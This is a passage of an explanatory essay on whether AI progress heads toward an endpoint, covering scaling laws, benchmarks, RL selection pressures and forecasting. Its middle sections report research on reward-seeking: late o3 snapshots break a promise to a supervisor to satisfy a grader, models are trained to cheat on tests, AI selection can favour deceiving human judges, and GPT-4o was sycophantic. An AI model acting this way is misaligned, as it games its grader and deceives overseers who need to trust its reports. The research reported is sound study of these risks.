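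### When deployment changes the environment

KataGo's attackers adapted to a system that had stopped learning. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that this is normal for deployed AI. They call today's methods solipsistic because developers train and test a system as if the rest of the world didn't react to it. After release, people change their habits, organisations rewrite their rules and other AI systems retrain. The system then faces a different environment from the one it learned in, partly because of its own actions.

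In one imagined case, AI booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and people can't dine in a city full of empty tables. Each system does well by the measure its developers trained it on, but the overall result is bad.

Trivedi and colleagues describe the effect with the chain rule from calculus:

change in deployed performance = direct effect of the new policy + effect of others' responses

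Suppose that, on past data, making phantom bookings more aggressively would have secured 3 more tables a night, but restaurants' responses reduce the number by 5. The training score rises by 3 while actual performance falls by 2. Trivedi and colleagues call this property "self-undermining" and prove that it occurs if others' responses are harmful and strong enough. Responses can also help, as when a company reorganises its records so that an AI system can read them more easily.

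Trivedi and colleagues give two reasons why even a very capable system might fail to predict how others will respond. A large deployment creates situations with no precedent in the data, and people may react to the prediction itself. For example, traders who learn that a pattern predicts share prices will trade on it until it disappears. Trivedi and colleagues contrast this with chess, "where self-play eventually exhausts the game tree". That overstates self-play, which has come nowhere near exhausting chess or Go.

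The more important difference is between pure conflict and mixed interests. In a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy guarantees a certain result even if the opponent knows it in advance. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. So adaptive opponents don't rule out an endpoint. But when interests partly coincide, there can be several stable outcomes. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and even a more skilled driver can't tell which is correct without knowing what the others do. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" for the process by which a society settles on good arrangements of this kind, and they doubt that a system trained alone will learn to take part in it.

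Genewein and colleagues reply that universal intelligence already covers this, because many of the environments it averages over change over time or contain other agents that respond to what the system does. So in principle, maximising the score doesn't produce a solipsistic superintelligence. They accept that the problem remains important in practice, because developers mostly test systems on static tasks. Joel Leibo is a co-author of both papers, so they don't come from opposing camps.

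The reply is correct about the definition. A restaurant that starts overbooking after three no-shows changes its behaviour by a fixed rule, so it can be part of a computable environment. But the Go experiments show that average performance can be a poor guide to the worst case. An opponent tailored to one system's weaknesses will usually need a long program, so it counts for very little in the score. After deployment, the system may meet that opponent most often, because attackers choose whichever method works.

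### When competition raises capability

In another experiment, Czarnecki and colleagues started with a group of weak programs and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that could beat the group on average. Small groups cycled. Once a group was large enough to contain the main styles of play, training reached the best available program in almost all the real games. In the Disc game, an artificial game built from cycles, no group was large enough. Competition therefore produces lasting improvement when newcomers must beat a wide range of rivals and most of what works against one also works against others. Otherwise, a newcomer can win by exploiting the current leader and then lose to a strategy the leader used to beat.

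Results between current rivals don't show whether they are improving or cycling. If two evenly matched programs each gain 200 points against a frozen opponent, they still score 50% against each other. The crabs and snails were in the same position when their claws and shells grew stronger together. Games against the frozen opponent reveal the improvement, as competition with the frozen ancestor did in Lenski's experiment. KataGo's developers publish its old versions, so anyone can make this comparison.

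Human Go players may have improved in this way while falling further behind the machines. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought six stones might be necessary. The commentator Park Jung-sang said that without ten years of learning from AI, humans would have struggled even with three. Three games are weak evidence, and Shin wasn't confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Before the match he said that beating it without a head start is currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

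Outside games, winning may also have little to do with being useful. Website owners compete for first place in search results, and search companies keep changing their ranking methods in response. Only one site can be first, however much everyone spends. Readers benefit if the easiest way to move up is to write a better page, but not if the easiest way is to fool the ranking program.

For a contest like cyber-defence, it would help to test each new system against both last year's attacks and attackers trained to beat it. The first test can show that the defence has improved, but a system can pass it and still fail the second, as the ring attacks on KataGo showed.

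## Are AI systems built toward a target or selected by their environment?

Developers who test a defence against old and new attacks keep the versions that do best, which is a form of selection. Like breeders, they also have goals. Whether AI development is closer to building toward a target or to selection depends on the stage. Developers train a language model first to predict text and then to score well on tasks. After that, it competes with other models for users.

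### The floor under prediction

In pretraining, a model reads a huge body of text and learns to predict each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. If it gives the token that comes next a probability of 50%, its error on that token, called the loss, is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At 10%, the loss is 2.30.

The average loss has a floor, because nobody can be sure how a sentence beginning "My sister's name is" will continue. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

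loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. The other two terms shrink toward zero as N and D grow, so the loss approaches 1.69. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. That loss corresponds, on average, to the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens, compared with five or six at a loss of 1.69.

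This is the part of AI that most resembles coding theory before 2001. It has one quantity to minimise, that quantity has a lower bound, and AI models of many sizes approach the bound along a smooth curve, so the directed-ascent model fits well.

Unlike Shannon's limit, which he proved, the loss floor is an estimate extrapolated from a curve. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data from one of the 2022 paper's charts and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Their own fit puts the floor at 1.82. The original and corrected formulas predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, 1.94 and 1.97, but further training could remove 0.25 of it under the original formula and only 0.16 under the corrected one.

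The floor also depends on the text being predicted. Computer code is more predictable than conversation, so a developer who adds code to the training mix lowers the floor without improving the model. A model that reached the floor would only be a perfect predictor of its text, including the mistakes. If 5% of the written answers to a certain sum are wrong, it would assign wrong answers a total probability of 5%.

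Pretraining has a target, a low loss, but the cost of serving users also influences how developers pursue it. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation. In 2024 Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. The 2022 formula gives a loss of 1.95 for a model like that, almost the same as Chinchilla's, for about a fifth more training computation. (Meta used different text, so the comparison is rough.) But the smaller model needs about a ninth as much computation as Chinchilla for every token it writes, and that matters more once millions of people are using it.

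### Whatever the grader rewards

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often a program, such as a set of tests that code has to pass.

This is similar enough to selection that researchers have borrowed its mathematics. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, the general form of Fisher's theorem, to track traits that the reward doesn't target. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task and mentions the grader in 20 of them. Of those 20 attempts, 10 pass (50%), and of the other 80, 24 pass (30%). If the next round copied the passing attempts in proportion, the share that mention the grader would rise from 20% to 29% (10 of 34), although nobody asked for the trait.

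Selection on scores can't separate two strategies that earn the same score. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell these models apart by changing what a model has learned about its grader.

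Researchers train two copies of one model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write code. If the first used double marks 90% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to describe a conflict because a model that had read only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing.

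To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method always identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it was less reliable for the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader.

They then applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capability and included no safety training. Over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over every other party grew from the early snapshots to the late ones. Contests without the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little, so the later snapshots were probably not just better at absorbing documents.

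The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its task without the tool.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot could look either more honest or much less honest than the early one, depending on what it had read about its grader. The trend was weaker on some of the coding tests, and none of these measurements were of the o3 that OpenAI released. But models trained to cheat on tests gave a similar result. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat, and its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, against 33 for the original. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points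 in the original to 15 in the cheating version. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, this difference matches Redwood's view of how deeply each model had learned to cheat.

### Why variety favours the grader

Attending to the grader increases reward in nearly every training task, while most other tricks do so in only a few. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, develops this into a quantitative theory called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they report confirming it in several reinforcement learning set-ups. The theory predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

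*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, reaches a similar conclusion from a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking wins if the environments are varied enough, however rare it is at the start. In a simplified version, each environment has a trick that works only there, while reward-seeking works in all of them but starts out 1,000 times rarer than any trick. Each strategy doubles for every 100 practice attempts in an environment where it works. With 2,000 attempts in a single environment, both strategies double 20 times, and reward-seeking stays 1,000 times rarer. If the same 2,000 attempts are spread evenly over 20 environments, each trick doubles only once while reward-seeking still doubles 20 times, which makes it about 500 times more common than any one trick.

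This complicates both sides of the argument about endpoints. A believer in universal AI can point out that AIXI is a pure reward-maximiser, so a system that becomes more sensitive to reward as its training broadens is moving in the predicted direction. A selectionist can answer that the change depended on how developers set up the training, and that nobody at OpenAI was aiming for it. Both are right, and the evidence suggests that if there is a general endpoint, it isn't the one developers have in mind.

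The direction of progress also depends on what models can practise. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI has been slower to learn to operate ordinary websites than to write code because a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project. It is also easy to check whether a parcel got ordered, but Amazon would block a thousand agents rehearsing the same purchase. Developers can build imitation websites, but this is slow and laborious. AI can therefore improve at very different speeds on two tasks of equal value, with equally distant upper limits, because one is easier to copy.

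### Benchmarks that retire

Developers then decide which model to release, and buyers decide which to use. Benchmarks guide many of these decisions, and researchers replace a benchmark once models have mastered it.

Models took little more than a year to pass the human baseline on GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks that Alex Wang and colleagues introduced in April 2018. Google's BERT scored 80.5 that October, and by the summer of 2019 the best model, XLNet, had scored 88.4, against 87.1 for people. Wang and colleagues had already released a harder successor, SuperGLUE, that May. They looked for tasks that educated English speakers could do and existing models couldn't, and kept only two from GLUE. Their best baseline model, built on BERT, scored 71.5, against 89.8 for people. In January 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score with 90.3, and researchers again moved on to harder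 tests.

Each test had a maximum score of 100 and models rose toward it, so a chart of either one looks like progress toward a target. The sequence of tests looks different, because designers chose the second test's tasks partly for being unsolved. A defender of endpoints can fairly reply that both tests measured language understanding and the second only extended the scale, and the strong correlations between benchmarks support this. But the reply holds only while each new test extends the old scale. Later benchmarks tested whether models could produce working software and complete errands, tasks people chose because they had come to want them from AI.

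Users also select AI systems, sometimes for traits they would not endorse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that public ridicule led the company to withdraw it within days. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favoured flattery. In trials, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought something was off. The ratings and the ridicule were both selection pressures from the model's environment.

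If different buyers want different things, models should diverge. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training data and practice tasks to AI developers, believes this is happening. He said in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that some laboratories are focusing on coding and others on businesses or consumers, and that he saw much more divergence than a year earlier. This is weak evidence on its own, because Scale AI profits if every market needs its own training tasks, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that Claude models are better at software than their general scores predict. That difference between developers is still small compared with what their models have in common.

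### AIs that design their successors

Humans have so far made most of these choices. Harris models a future in which AI systems design their own successors and humans decide only how much computing power each one gets, which is its fitness in the model.

Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, so a population can move around a fitness landscape and settle near a peak. An AI could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with an infinite branching tree. Each program is a point on the tree, its possible successors branch off from it, and no path returns to an earlier program.

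A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B and its descendants all have fitness 1.5. After ten generations, A's line has grown by a factor of 3 and B's by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. Harris calls the long-run average growth per generation the lineage exponent. A descendant's lineage exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's long-run growth already includes that of its best branch.

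Fitness need not increase in this set-up. The tree might be a single line in which every program designs a slightly worse one, leaving nothing better to select. Fisher's theorem doesn't guarantee an increase here either, because it assumes that offspring match their parents.

Harris proves that average fitness converges on the highest reachable value if two conditions hold:

1. Fitness has an upper bound.
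2. Every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further copies of itself.

Locking preserves gains in fitness. Suppose locked copies with fitness 1.9 make up a tenth of the population, and everything else averages 1.5. After 20 generations, the locked copies make up 93%. If another line later reaches 1.95, it will leave locked copies too, and these will take over in turn. The weaker condition that every program has some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself isn't enough, because average fitness can then go up and down forever. Locking isn't enough either if fitness has no upper bound, because each new record-breaker can have enough successors to outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even if most of those successors are useless.

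So selection among self-designing AIs can produce an endpoint, but a narrower one than the directed-ascent model requires. The endpoint is a level of fitness, and the programs themselves may never stop changing. In one of Harris's examples, the successive designs have fitness 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the average tends to 1, which no program ever reaches. The endpoint also depends on which programs can be reached from the first one, so two companies that start from different programs could converge on different values. And fitness in the model depends only on the program, not on time or on what rivals are doing, so the theorem assumes the one kind of environment in which the two models of progress were most likely to give the same result.

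The fittest systems may not be the ones people want. Suppose humans allocate computing power partly by judging the systems, so that a system's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving the judges. If capability can contribute up to 8 and deception up to 4, the population converges on a fitness of 12, with both at their maximum. This assumes the two evolve independently. If deception used up resources that a system needed for capability, selection would favour whichever mixture scored highest.

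Harris suggests that purely objective tests would remove the pressure to deceive human judges, but concedes that systems could still exploit the tests. Højmark and colleagues' results show that such exploitation is a serious problem. The grader in their documents was automated, and the late snapshot broke its promises in order to satisfy it.

### Where the comparison with natural selection fails

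No program in Harris's tree has two parents, so the tree leaves out merging. In practice, developers constantly copy one another. Nearly every large language model descends from the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), count such copying among several ways AI development differs from natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich are replying to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between AI systems will favour selfish ones. Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet these conditions, but object that the conditions are so minimal that a process can meet them and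 still be very unlike the evolution of wild animals. AI developers have foresight, as other inventors do, and can design a new system from scratch. They also decide which systems to copy and which to abandon.

Boudry and Friederich consider this control over copying the most important difference, because it matters even where the variation is random. They compare it to domestication. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, but breeders control which dogs mate, and many breeds are docile because breeders didn't let aggressive dogs reproduce. Domestication can also produce dangerous animals, such as fighting dogs, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich use "going feral" to describe AI systems copying themselves without human control, and they would expect selfishness to evolve as it does in the wild only if that happened.

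The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong because developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and no practical amount of testing rules out a rare catastrophic failure. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests will miss the problem about 90% of the time. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing about genes. He adds that an AI system has nothing at stake when it deceives someone, because its future copies don't depend on the outcome.

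That last claim is plausible for a single conversation with a finished model, but much less so for training, where behaviour the grader approves of becomes more common whether or not it deserves approval. GPT-4o's flattery spread this way under complete human control. Breeders can also get traits they didn't intend, and the risk grows when they can see only the outside of the animal.

Breeders, like inventors, needn't all pursue the same goal. They have made greyhounds very fast and dachshunds very good at following badgers underground, and the two breeds are not converging. Directed selection produces a common destination only if the people directing it want the same thing, or if there is only one good way to get what they want.

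### Do models arrive at one picture of the world?

The best-known argument that there is only one good way to represent the world is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed in 2024. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. Huh and colleagues argue that as models get better, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design and even if one learns from text and another from images. The more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. If this is right, developers with quite different goals will still build models with much the same representations.

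Huh and colleagues tested this hypothesis with about 1,000 pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They then did the same for the captions with a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models, as the hypothesis predicts. But even the highest average overlap was only about 16%, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

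Later tests have had mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell built a program that translates one text model's representations into another's without seeing both models' representations of the same text. The translations were often very close to the second model's own representations, with a similarity of up to 0.92 out of 1. This would hardly be possible unless the models arranged sentences in similar ways.

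Two studies from 2026 found weaker evidence of convergence. Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that some standard measures give larger networks higher similarity scores even when there is no real similarity. When they corrected for this by shuffling the data to see what score chance alone would produce, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, although models still agreed on which items were close neighbours. Sophia Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with millions of examples and found substantially less agreement. Among 1,000 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a beagle on a sofa may be the other dogs, which both models will find. Millions of pictures include many beagles on sofas, and the models differ on which are most alike. Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models no longer followed the trend toward closer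 agreement with vision models.

These results support convergence on broad categories but give little reason to expect convergence on detail. Huh and colleagues partly acknowledge another possible explanation for even the broad agreement. People wrote the text, took the photographs and designed the networks, and most developers use similar designs and web data. As with the 23 inventors of the light bulb, agreement among models trained in one environment can't show what models from another environment would have learned. A fairer test would compare systems whose data people had not selected, such as one trained on weather measurements and another on whale recordings.

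The hypothesis also describes only what models represent, which doesn't determine what they do. Two companies could start with models that have identical representations, and one could reward its model for finding flaws in software while the other rewards its model for keeping lonely people company.

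## Can forecasters tell an upper limit from a slowdown?

Companies that reward their models differently will produce different trends, but a forecaster usually sees only the trends. The forecaster fits a curve to past scores and extends it, and by choosing the curve's shape, assumes either that there is a limit or that there isn't.

### Curves that start out alike

An exponential curve grows by the same percentage in every period and never slows down. A power law also grows forever, but its percentage growth keeps falling. An S-curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential, gains most per period when it is halfway to its limit, and then levels off. The usual formula for an S-curve that starts at 1 is:

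level at time *t* = *L* ÷ (1 + (*L* − 1) × e^(−*t*))

where *L* is the limit. The table compares two S-curves with the power law (1 + *t*/10)^10 and the exponential e^*t*. All four start at 1 and at first grow at practically the same rate.

| Time | S-curve, limit 100 | S-curve, limit 1,000 | Power law, no limit | Exponential, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
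| 5 | 60 | 129 | 58 | 148 |
| 7 | 92 | 523 | 202 | 1,097 |
| 10 | 99.6 | 957 | 1,024 | 22,026 |

At time 2 the two S-curves differ by less than 6%, although one limit is ten times the other. If measurements are off by 10%, nobody can tell which limit applies, or whether there is one. By time 5 the S-curves are far apart, but the lower one is easy to confuse with the power law. Someone who measures 60 and concludes that growth will stop near 100 could be wrong by a factor of ten at time 10.

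Growth rates would help distinguish the curves, because at time 5 the lower S-curve is growing at 40% of its original rate and the power law at 67%. But estimating a growth rate takes much better data than estimating a level. Lenski's group needed more than a thousand extra competitions to separate two such curves for its bacteria.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids S-curves because small differences in early data can change where the curve levels off. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, says they can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (the levels at which the curve flattens out). METR had seen no slowdown to fit with an S-curve, and an exponential matched its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did.

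A large error in estimating a limit can affect forecasts of dates less than forecasts of levels. The S-curve with a limit of 100 reaches half its limit at time 4.6, and the one with a limit of 1,000 does so at time 6.9. If an ability doubles every four months, a limit ten times higher delays the halfway point by 3.3 doublings, or about thirteen months.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a two-decade argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis about the shape of technological progress. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but thinks each new technology builds on the last, so that the series as a whole rises exponentially. Modis thinks the series is the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

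Neither curve shows whether technology has a target endpoint. Kurzweil's exponential has no upper limit, yet he calls the Singularity our "destiny". He expects this merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. A supporter of the selection model could accept each of his S-curves as a design reaching its local peak, and expect more S-curves as long as the environment keeps changing.

### Scales with and without a top

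The way forecasters measure progress can make it seem to reach a limit. A percentage score has to level off at 100, or lower if the answer key contains mistakes. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of this mathematics test in early 2026, and Fable 5 later scored 88%. Under the formula that Ho and colleagues use to link capability to scores, a rise in ability that lifts a score from 10% to 88% would, if repeated, add only 12 more points and bring it to 99.8%.

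Researchers then switch to a harder test, which breaks the trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* shows how little one test helps in predicting progress on the next. Someone with a chart of speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

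Ratings have no built-in top, which makes them easier to extrapolate. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a famous success. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. They only had to work out when one rating would pass another, so it didn't matter whether chess has a limit. But an open-ended scale can also hide a limit. Near perfect play, most games are draws, and the ratings of two players who always draw would stay level and stop rising, even if one understood much more than the other.

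The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has no maximum score either. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5 had a score of 161 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Its successor, Fable 5.2, set a record of 174 in November. That 13-point gain is nearly a year's worth at the earlier rate, so the index shows no sign of levelling off.

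Whether AI progress is linear or exponential depends partly on the unit of measurement. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that about five points on this index correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model can finish 80% of the time. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase in task length. The same models would trace a straight line on the index, an exponential in task length and an S-curve on any single percentage test.

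### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's measure is the best-known attempt to put AI progress in units that people understand. METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert, though the model itself may take only minutes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. If a model usually completes one-hour tasks, usually fails at four-hour tasks and completes half of those in between, its horizon is about two hours.

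Horizons doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but this estimate depends on which tasks METR includes. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software. Most of the resulting changes in the estimates came from the new task set. The table gives three models' horizons in minutes, with METR's 95% ranges in brackets.

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
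|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (late 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

With the new tasks, METR's estimates went down for older models and up for newer ones. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. METR considers the new tasks better, but says they probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. People had attempted only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

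Scores on a percentage test level off once models master it, but METR's estimates become more uncertain, because the models fail too few tasks to show where their ability ends. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Its time horizon was about 12 hours, twice that of a model released two months earlier, but the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

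*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

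A working year is about fifty times as long as a working week, which is 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would get from a week to a year in about 20 months, around the middle of 2028. At the older rate of 196 days per doubling, it would take three years. Both forecasts assume exponential growth with no limit, so the sixteen-month difference between them comes only from the choice of doubling time.

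The update also included tasks that call for judgment, where the results were different. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often AI agents complete real research tasks inside the company. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

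Naam calculates from such figures that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. But Naam also finds that the length of real tasks models could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A fixed difference in speed between newcomers and experienced people can't explain why the gap keeps widening.

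This is good evidence that forecasts based on METR's tasks don't carry over to messier work. It isn't evidence of a limit, because success rates at OpenAI were still rising, including from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

### How well has extrapolation worked?

Gordon Moore, whose prediction about computer chips is the most famous technological extrapolation, tracked several quantities in the 1960s, including cost per transistor, number of pins and circuit speed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that after some years it became clear that the number of transistors per chip followed a neat curve. The semiconductor industry later built the curve into its official roadmap. So Moore's law is partly the most regular of several trends and partly a target that companies worked to meet.

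In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues ran a fairer test, using cost and production data for 62 technologies, many of them chemicals and some little known. For each technology, they fitted six formulas to the data available by some past year and checked the forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, gave the best forecasts. In it, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total production to date doubles. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, came a close second.

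Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of total production, is hard to distinguish from a steady percentage fall each year. Production has usually grown exponentially, and in that case both predict the same thing. Their predictions differ once annual production stops growing. Suppose a product costs $100, each doubling of total production cuts that cost by 20%, and manufacturers have made 2 million units and now make 1 million a year. The next doubling takes two years, the one after that four, and the third eight, so the cost is $80 after two years, $64 after six and about $51 after fourteen. On a chart against time, the cost seems to be approaching a limit, but it is falling more slowly only because each doubling takes longer. Wright's law sets no minimum cost above zero.

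Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out in 2016 how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They used 53 technologies and treated each year's change in cost as a steady trend plus a random shock. In a simplified version of their result, the typical error of a forecast, on a logarithmic scale, is:

typical error = size of yearly shocks × √(τ + τ² ÷ *m*)

Here τ is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks adding up, and the second from error in estimating the trend. For a technology with 30 years of data, a cost that falls by 10% a year and yearly shocks of about 15%, the typical error is a factor of 1.4 after five years and 2.4 after twenty. The best guess for the cost after twenty years is 12% of today's, but anything from 5% to 29% is within the typical error. With only seven years of data, about as much as METR has, the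 twenty-year factor would be 3.7.

Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors matched the real errors well. This supports simple extrapolation over a decade or so, as long as the forecaster states a range. It is weaker evidence about limits, because Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had clearly been improving, and a cost can fall by half many times before it nears any physical minimum.

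S-curves have a mixed record even where a limit certainly exists. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72% of people. Fisher and Severini report that it is now about 92% in the United States. The share of people online can't exceed 100%, but the fitted limit was much lower because adoption had temporarily slowed. The spread of smartphones a few years later probably brought many of the remaining people online. Modis had presented the number as a rough illustration and acknowledged that later data could change the curve.

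Fisher and Severini conclude that an S-curve suits a quantity with a maximum, such as a percentage, but that applying it to history as a whole assumes what it is meant to explain. They are equally critical of exponential curves. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

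They argue more broadly that disagreements about the long-term future of AI rest on beliefs about history that technical knowledge can't settle. They describe three possible worlds. If obstacles to innovation multiply faster than new ideas, progress stagnates. If obstacles and ideas keep pace, growth is steady, and if ideas multiply faster, growth accelerates. They also warn that believing in rapid progress can help cause it, because companies and governments that expect a decisive technology will race to build it first. Moore's law shows that a forecast can help cause the progress it predicts.

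Nobody can test a theory of progress since the Big Bang, but Nagy's and Farmer's groups tested thousands of forecasts over years and decades, the range that matters for most decisions about AI. The claim that questions about technological progress can't have scientific answers therefore goes too far.

### Evidence that would point to a limit

A single flat curve is weak evidence of an upper limit, since it may only show that the test has no harder questions left. Stronger evidence would be a slowdown on several unrelated measures, such as scores in mathematics, software and vision all rising more slowly in the same year, on tests that still had plenty of unsolved problems. The measures would need to be independent, because indexes built from the same benchmarks would slow together simply because they share data. Even then, the cause might not be a limit on capability, since a shortage of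 chips or electricity would also slow progress in every field at once.

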